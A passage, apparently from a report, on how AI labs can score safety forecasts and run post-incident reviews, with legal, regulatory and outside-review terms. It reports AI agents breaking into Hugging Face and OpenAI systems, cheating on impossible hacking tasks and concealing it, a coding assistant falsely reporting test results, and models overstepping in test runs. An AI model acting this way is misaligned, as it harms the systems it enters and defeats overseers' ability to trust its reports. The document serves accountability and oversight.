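If a manager punishes misses ten times as severely as false alarms, a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% does best by reporting about 34%. If the manager instead punishes false alarms ten times as severely, because they delay launches, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% does best by reporting about 4%. In both cases the register would look precise but would mainly reflect which kind of error the manager dislikes more.

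Punishing every miss also encourages people to hedge. The fictional lab described earlier counts a miss when something happens that had a forecast probability of 20% or less. A forecaster who says 21% for every 5% risk will never record a miss on those risks. Scoring can detect this, because the forecaster's expected Brier score worsens from 0.048 to 0.073. But a forecaster who writes only that a risk "cannot be excluded" has given no number to score.

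Prizes create a different problem because they can reward exaggeration. Suppose ten people forecast five independent events, each with an 80% chance, and the best average score wins a bonus. Nine of them honestly say 80%, and the tenth says 100%. The tenth wins if all five events happen, which has about a 33% chance. If the other nine share the remaining wins equally, each has about a 7% chance. The exaggerator's expected score is worse, at 0.20 compared with 0.16, but the bonus depends only on coming first.

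### Pressures inside a lab

At an AI company, a forecast of danger can delay a product worth a lot of money, while any harm from an overly optimistic forecast may appear months later and be hard to trace. This can bias forecasts even when nobody lies. Forecasters can ask for more evidence when the news is bad than when it is good, or round a 14% risk down to 10%. Junior employees also have a reason not to contradict a research director, because doing so risks an immediate argument and nobody may ever notice the benefit.

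People who build safeguards often know best how they might fail, so it makes sense for them to forecast the results. But an engineer who predicts that a new fraud filter will miss half of all fraud is criticising their own work, and an optimistic forecast may help justify the filter's budget. The lab should keep the engineer's forecast and get another from someone whose reputation doesn't depend on the filter. If the engineer's forecasts are consistently more optimistic and less accurate than the other person's, the engineer's stake in the work is probably part of the reason.

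Reorganisations can change these incentives. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's merger of its safety and research organisations was meant to allow a "more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Closer involvement could get warnings to decision-makers sooner, but it could also give the people who judge a model's risks a larger stake in releasing it. To help judge which effect is stronger, a lab could compare the accuracy and direction of its forecasts before and after such a change.

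### Public evidence on candour at OpenAI

In October 2026, David Robinson published an essay about resigning from OpenAI. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson had worked there for three and a half years and overseen safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. He argued that the company relied too much on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerged. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its models within what it could safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

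Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, so he was mainly criticising the pace and the lack of protection against ordinary human mistakes. The article also reports that OpenAI shelved a model launch that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This supports the claim that OpenAI sometimes holds models back, but one shelved launch can't show whether it does so often enough.

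Robinson's essay is an informed criticism of OpenAI's standards, but only indirect evidence about whether staff there feel able to speak. A dispute the following week is more direct evidence. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a breach of trust. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was part of his job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers believe the company used pretexts to punish them, which OpenAI denies.

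Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" and that everyone was "left guessing where the line is". They wrote that employees could disagree openly until the dismissals, and that 394 of them had signed a petition about the pace of AI development. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

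Outsiders can't tell from this which side is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, employees who don't understand which conduct was unacceptable may become more cautious than the company wants. If it didn't, they have a much stronger reason to keep quiet. These accounts come from four people who left one company, three of them in a dispute with it, so they can't show how most of its staff feel, let alone staff at other labs. Anonymous surveys would help, especially if a lab asked a specific question, such as whether employees had held back a safety concern in the past six months.

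### Rules for names, pay and discipline

A lab should settle these rules before its first review, since employees will suspect any rule that managers write during a controversy.

The register has to name forecasters so that they can learn from their own scores. A case file can use roles instead, although in a small team everyone will know who the "head of cyber evaluations" is. Individual scores should go to the forecaster and the person who runs the register, who can use them to give more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Other managers should see results by team and method. The case file should list everyone who approved a release, however senior, by role and with the information they had at the time.

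Pay should not depend on individual forecast scores, the number of misses or a place in a ranking, partly because small samples make these measures unreliable. Suppose two people forecast independent events that each have a 10% chance of happening, and one correctly says 10% while the other says 20%. After ten events, the worse forecaster will have the better Brier score about 26% of the time. This falls to 4% after about 100 events, but a lab's events are seldom independent. Managers can still reward people for recording forecasts on time, explaining them clearly and reporting problems.

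When a lab decides promotions for jobs that consist mainly of forecasting, it could count a long record of scored forecasts as one piece of evidence, provided that the candidates answered similar questions. It shouldn't count dissent or a single miss. For senior jobs, the lab should also consider how a candidate has treated people who brought bad news.

Most failures should stay in the review. A few kinds of conduct should leave it:

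| Stays in the review | Goes to a disciplinary process |
|---|---|
| A forecast was badly wrong, even if serious harm followed. | Someone altered or deleted a forecast to hide what it had said. |
| Someone forgot a check or misread a result. | Someone deliberately hid a serious risk from the people deciding on a release. |
| A team had got used to skipping a step. | Someone kept skipping the step after a clear warning, although the lab had made it practical to follow. |
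| An employee raised a false alarm in good faith. | A manager punished an employee for raising a concern. |

Reviewers who find evidence of the conduct in the right-hand column should stop questioning that person and refer the matter to two people outside the person's management chain. Those two should decide whether to start a disciplinary process, using a file that omits how much harm followed. If they start one, different people should investigate, and the person should hear the allegation and be able to answer it. The technical review can continue in the meantime, because other models may have the same fault. Employees also need to know in advance whether disciplinary investigators can use what they say in the review, particularly if they fear a lawsuit.

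The lab should tell its staff once a year how many cases went to a disciplinary process and how many of those were about managers, as long as the numbers don't identify anyone. If every case over several years is about junior staff, someone from outside management should reread the reviews of senior decisions.

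## Confidentiality, legal exposure and outside reviewers

A lab can promise not to punish employees for what they say in a review, but a court or regulator may still read what they said. American hospitals face the same problem, which lawmakers have partly addressed by keeping many hospital reviews out of lawsuits. AI labs appear to have no equivalent protection, so they have to decide what to write down, who may see it and when to let outsiders investigate.

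### How the law protects hospital reviews

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to let a patient's estate see the minutes of staff meetings about the death. It reasoned that doctors would stop criticising one another frankly if their remarks could become evidence in a malpractice suit. Nearly every state has a peer-review privilege law with the same aim. In California, for example, people who sue a hospital generally can't obtain the records of its peer-review committees or make members testify about the discussion. They can still get the patient's chart and ask the doctors what happened. Federal courts have often refused to apply the privilege to federal claims, such as discrimination.

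Congress added national protection with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the act, a hospital collects reports and analyses in a separate system and sends them to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that studies errors from many hospitals. With narrow exceptions, lawyers can't subpoena this material or use it as evidence. One exception allows its use in a criminal case if a judge first reviews it in private and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime that nobody can reasonably get elsewhere. The act doesn't cover medical records, bills or anything the hospital keeps for another purpose. In 2016 the health department said that a hospital can't shield a report it owes to a regulator by also sending it to a patient safety organisation.

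Critics object that these laws hide facts from patients. A chart may record that a patient bled to death, but not that the surgeon's colleagues had already discussed the same mistake twice. In 2004, 81% of Florida voters approved a constitutional amendment that gave patients access to hospital records of harmful incidents. Hospitals argued that the 2005 act overrode the amendment, but in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that it did not do so for reports that Florida law required.

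It is also unclear how much the secrecy increases candour. In 1999 the lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared states and found no sign that stronger privilege led hospitals to report more disciplinary action against doctors, though this is only indirect evidence about what people say in meetings. Openness may also harm hospitals less than they fear. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling across Michigan at the time, so the policy may explain only part of the fall.

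### What labs have instead

No American statute appears to give AI companies a similar privilege for safety reviews. Some judges have extended the reasoning in *Bredice* to other industries, but a lab couldn't rely on this. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect the minutes of a cruise ship's safety committee, partly because companies have many other reasons to hold routine safety reviews. A monthly review of failed forecasts is much like that committee's meetings, so a court might refuse to protect its minutes too.

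Labs have attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that it can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers. But it doesn't cover the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer that testers saw agents reach the internet in May, the email may be privileged, but someone suing the company can still ask the engineer under oath what the testers saw. Federal courts in California ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication, so inviting a lawyer to a meeting about forecasting won't make the meeting privileged.

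A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Capital One, an American bank, tried to use this rule after a 2019 data breach. Its lawyers had commissioned a security firm to report on the causes, but the court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have needed a similar one even without a lawsuit. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant had already received copies.

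Legal privilege belongs to the company, not the employee, so managers can later give an employee's statements to prosecutors. If the company shows a privileged document to an outside evaluator, it may also lose the right to withhold that document from others. In European competition investigations, correspondence with a company's in-house lawyers is not privileged, and the European Commission might take the same view under the EU AI Act.

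In American federal courts, people suing a company generally can't use a repair it made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault. A lab therefore has less to fear from fixing its simulator than its managers may assume, although the analysis that led to the fix may not have the same protection.

### What regulators can demand

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena isn't an accusation. A company that receives one can withhold privileged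 documents but normally has to list them.

Investigators would likely ask for a lab's forecast register. If the lab had publicly called a risk "very low" while its register gave that risk a 15% chance, a regulator could use the register to argue that the lab misled its customers. Some lawyers would therefore advise against keeping one. But a register could also help show that a lab sincerely put the risk at 2%, had good reasons and was unlucky. Without one, investigators would have to reconstruct the lab's expectations from stray messages, probably including somebody's most alarming remark. Keeping the register and making public statements consistent with it is safer than not having one.

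California and the European Union also require companies to report some incidents without being asked:

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026 | AI Act, with deadlines in the voluntary code of practice |
| What companies must report | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception by a model that evades its developer's controls | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
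| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm (5 for a cybersecurity breach) |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's list of reportable incidents is narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so it would count only if the agents' deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, but it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law may not last in its present form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill that would have overridden much state law.

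The European code requires more explanation, including a root-cause analysis that covers the model outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. A signatory will therefore need some of the same material as a forecast review. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, though some lawyers argue that the law exempts this kind of research. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

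Neither duty would reveal most forecast misses. False alarms, near misses and a coding assistant's false claims about its tests would usually stay inside the company. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on both companies, argues that people know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents attacked someone else. That claim is hard to prove, but the attack did give an outside company its own evidence and a reason to publish it.

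### Open, privileged and two-part records

A lab could publish its reviews in full, so that outsiders could check them and other labs could learn from them. But staff might say less, and attackers might learn how to get around safeguards. The lab could instead run every review through its lawyers. This might protect some of the discussion from disclosure, but engineers couldn't circulate the results freely, and the protection could still fail, as it did for Capital One.

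A third option is to record the facts of a failed forecast separately from the analysis, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for air accidents in the United States. The Board publishes both, but people who sue for damages can use the investigators' factual reports in court and not the Board's conclusions about the cause. A lab can copy the separation but not the legal protection, which comes from a statute.

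For the fictional lab's coding assistant, a two-part record might look like this:

| Factual part | Discussion part |
|---|---|
| The dated 5% forecast, its reasons and any dissent | Theories that people suggested and then dropped |
| The 64 false reports in 10,000 sessions and how reviewers counted them | Frank opinions about whether a team had been careless |
| The experiment with software crashes | Questions for the company's lawyers, kept in a separate document |
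| The decision, its owner, its deadline and its test | Disagreements about the wording of the conclusion |

The factual part should be fit for a regulator or outside reviewer to read. It should include any dissent that people expressed before the outcome, because those warnings are facts of the case. If the lab moved them to the discussion part, it would hide what Florida's voters wanted to see.

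The discussion part should be short, since a court may still order the lab to produce it. The lab should decide before anything goes wrong how long to keep it, and stop all deletion once it expects a lawsuit or investigation. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. The facilitator should explain at the start of each review that the lab will limit who reads the notes but can't guarantee secrecy. Some people will say less after hearing this, but they would have more reason to feel betrayed if they first learned from a subpoena that the notes could be disclosed.

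### Six days at OpenAI

With a two-part record, the lab still chooses the facts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face, is the best-documented attempt to let outsiders choose some of them. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August.

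OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records the team read came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, the effect of the hacking test itself. The team found that the test had contributed, because an estimated 30–40% of its targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

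That answer is useful but one-sided, because the list of questions left out how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could report that the test was partly responsible, but not whether the training was too. The terms also excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The agreed dates left out the early warnings in May, which a forecast review would have needed most, and the agents' further break-ins at OpenAI after July 13.

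#### What the investigators could see

OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 records of individual agents, with their unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The team also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It couldn't search the company's systems itself or run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

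On their first two visits, the investigators relied on about 285 records, roughly a fifth of the final number. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators objected that the set was incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them records from a broader search. They checked the new set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the records for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the messages. This is a good test for any outside review. To be 95% sure that at least 95% of messages are traceable, reviewers who draw 100 need to trace at least 99.

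The extra visits both confirmed and changed the findings. The team had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the cheating.

The investigators couldn't read everything in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. This was awkward because Sol had also taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of Sol lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

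#### Whether the terms were fair

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, down from over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

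Some readers argued that a report on these terms shouldn't be called independent, because a company that dislikes the result can decline to invite the investigators again. The report gives this some support, since METR admits that the possibility of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR still stands by its conclusions.

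METR defends the review by saying that outsiders got unusually rich evidence while OpenAI was still investigating, and that the company gave them more when they asked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, calls it "an excellent precedent". It was valuable as a first attempt, and the public learned far more about the agents than a company statement would probably have revealed. But it would be a poor precedent if other companies copied its narrow scope, because a lab could then let outsiders examine the model's behaviour but not the lab's own decisions.

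### What METR asked for and what it got

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or thoroughly reviewing the work. METR had already counted 44 incidents at major developers. The proposal can be compared with what the two companies agreed to:

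| METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Not the main one | Not stated in the announcement |
| Read complete records | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Wide access, including records from outside the period of the incidents |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Search the training data for causes | Out of scope | Not stated in the announcement |
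| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

Anthropic announced its agreement in September, when it published its own analysis of its cybersecurity incidents. The terms look considerably better than OpenAI's, but their value depends on what METR can publish. As of 5 November, METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, had no report on those incidents. The list also leaves out the OpenAI investigation, so it may be incomplete.

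An outside reviewer that runs the test itself is in a stronger position because it already has the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute could therefore report on Claude Mythos 5 without needing Anthropic to choose the dates. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, alongside an independent report on the institute's website. The model had overstepped in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

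### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed arguments that Anthropic made before anything had visibly gone wrong, so these reviews are more like checking a forecast than investigating an accident.

In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). METR broadly agreed but doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might recognise that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so similar behaviour might remain undetected. METR deserves some credit for this warning, although it was general, because Anthropic later discovered the January incident involving an early version of the same model.

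In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research and development was very low. A forecast register should distinguish criticism that an argument is too weak from criticism that the risk is high.

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Evidence left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

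A register should record whether a low risk estimate depends on the model's limited capabilities or on well-tested safeguards. A forecast based on limited capabilities has to be redone whenever a more capable model arrives, whereas some of the evidence about safeguards might carry over.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the early warning had failed, which would be a forecast miss without any harm.

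#### More access, more redaction

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the internal risk report, and they called their own review relatively lightweight.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

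That power mattered within weeks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, saying that the information could speed up its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where another expert might disagree.

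The review with the weaker terms lost nothing to redaction, while the one with deep access lost most of its best evidence. People who see more secrets have more to remove, so heavy redaction isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, and the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. A second outsider with the same access could check whether the first had interpreted the hidden evidence reasonably. METR did a version of this for Anthropic itself in a 2025 review, when it compared a public risk report with the full text and found the redactions justified on balance.

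#### How independent METR is

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can take back. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

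METR's verdicts on Anthropic have been critical enough to suggest that these ties don't prevent it from reaching unwelcome conclusions, although outsiders can't tell what it might have written without them. Money may be less of a limit than it was, since METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a lab, unlike a bank, can remove the people reviewing it.

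Outside access also creates a security risk for labs, because every organisation that holds a lab's secrets gives attackers another target. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### When to bring in outsiders

Three people, six days and $400,000 of computing would be absurd for a forecast that missed a benchmark score by ten points. A lab could require an outside review when any of these is true:

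- Its model harmed people or entered systems outside the company, or only luck prevented this.
- The failed forecast supported a public safety claim or a report to a regulator.
- Everyone senior enough to lead the review had approved the decision in question.
- A serious failure has returned after the lab said it had fixed the cause.

Of the fictional lab's six cases, the voice fraud clearly qualifies for outside review because customers lost money. The broken Portuguese filter also qualifies if it could have exposed customers to serious fraud, since a tester found it by chance. The false alarm and the spam forecast can stay internal. Once a year, an outsider should also pick a few internal reviews at random and compare their factual parts with the original logs, which would make it riskier to leave out inconvenient facts.

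Outside reviewers must be able to follow the evidence beyond the dates and questions the lab chose. They need the original register, including deleted or replaced entries, the complete logs, and private interviews with staff and contractors. If a model's behaviour is part of the question, they need to run that model, so the lab should preserve a secure copy. They should also see the lab's planned fixes. They don't normally need its lawyers' advice, and withholding it avoids a dispute over whether the lab has given up legal privilege.

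The lab may remove trade secrets, personal details and instructions that would help attackers, but not conclusions. Outside reviewers should be free to publish who paid them, what they asked for and didn't get, and how much of their most important evidence the lab removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, shows that several companies can take part in one such review. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

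The agreement should also set a publication date, such as 90 days after the work begins, and require a short interim statement if the investigation isn't finished by then. The lab should sign the agreement before an incident, when neither side knows which facts will be embarrassing.
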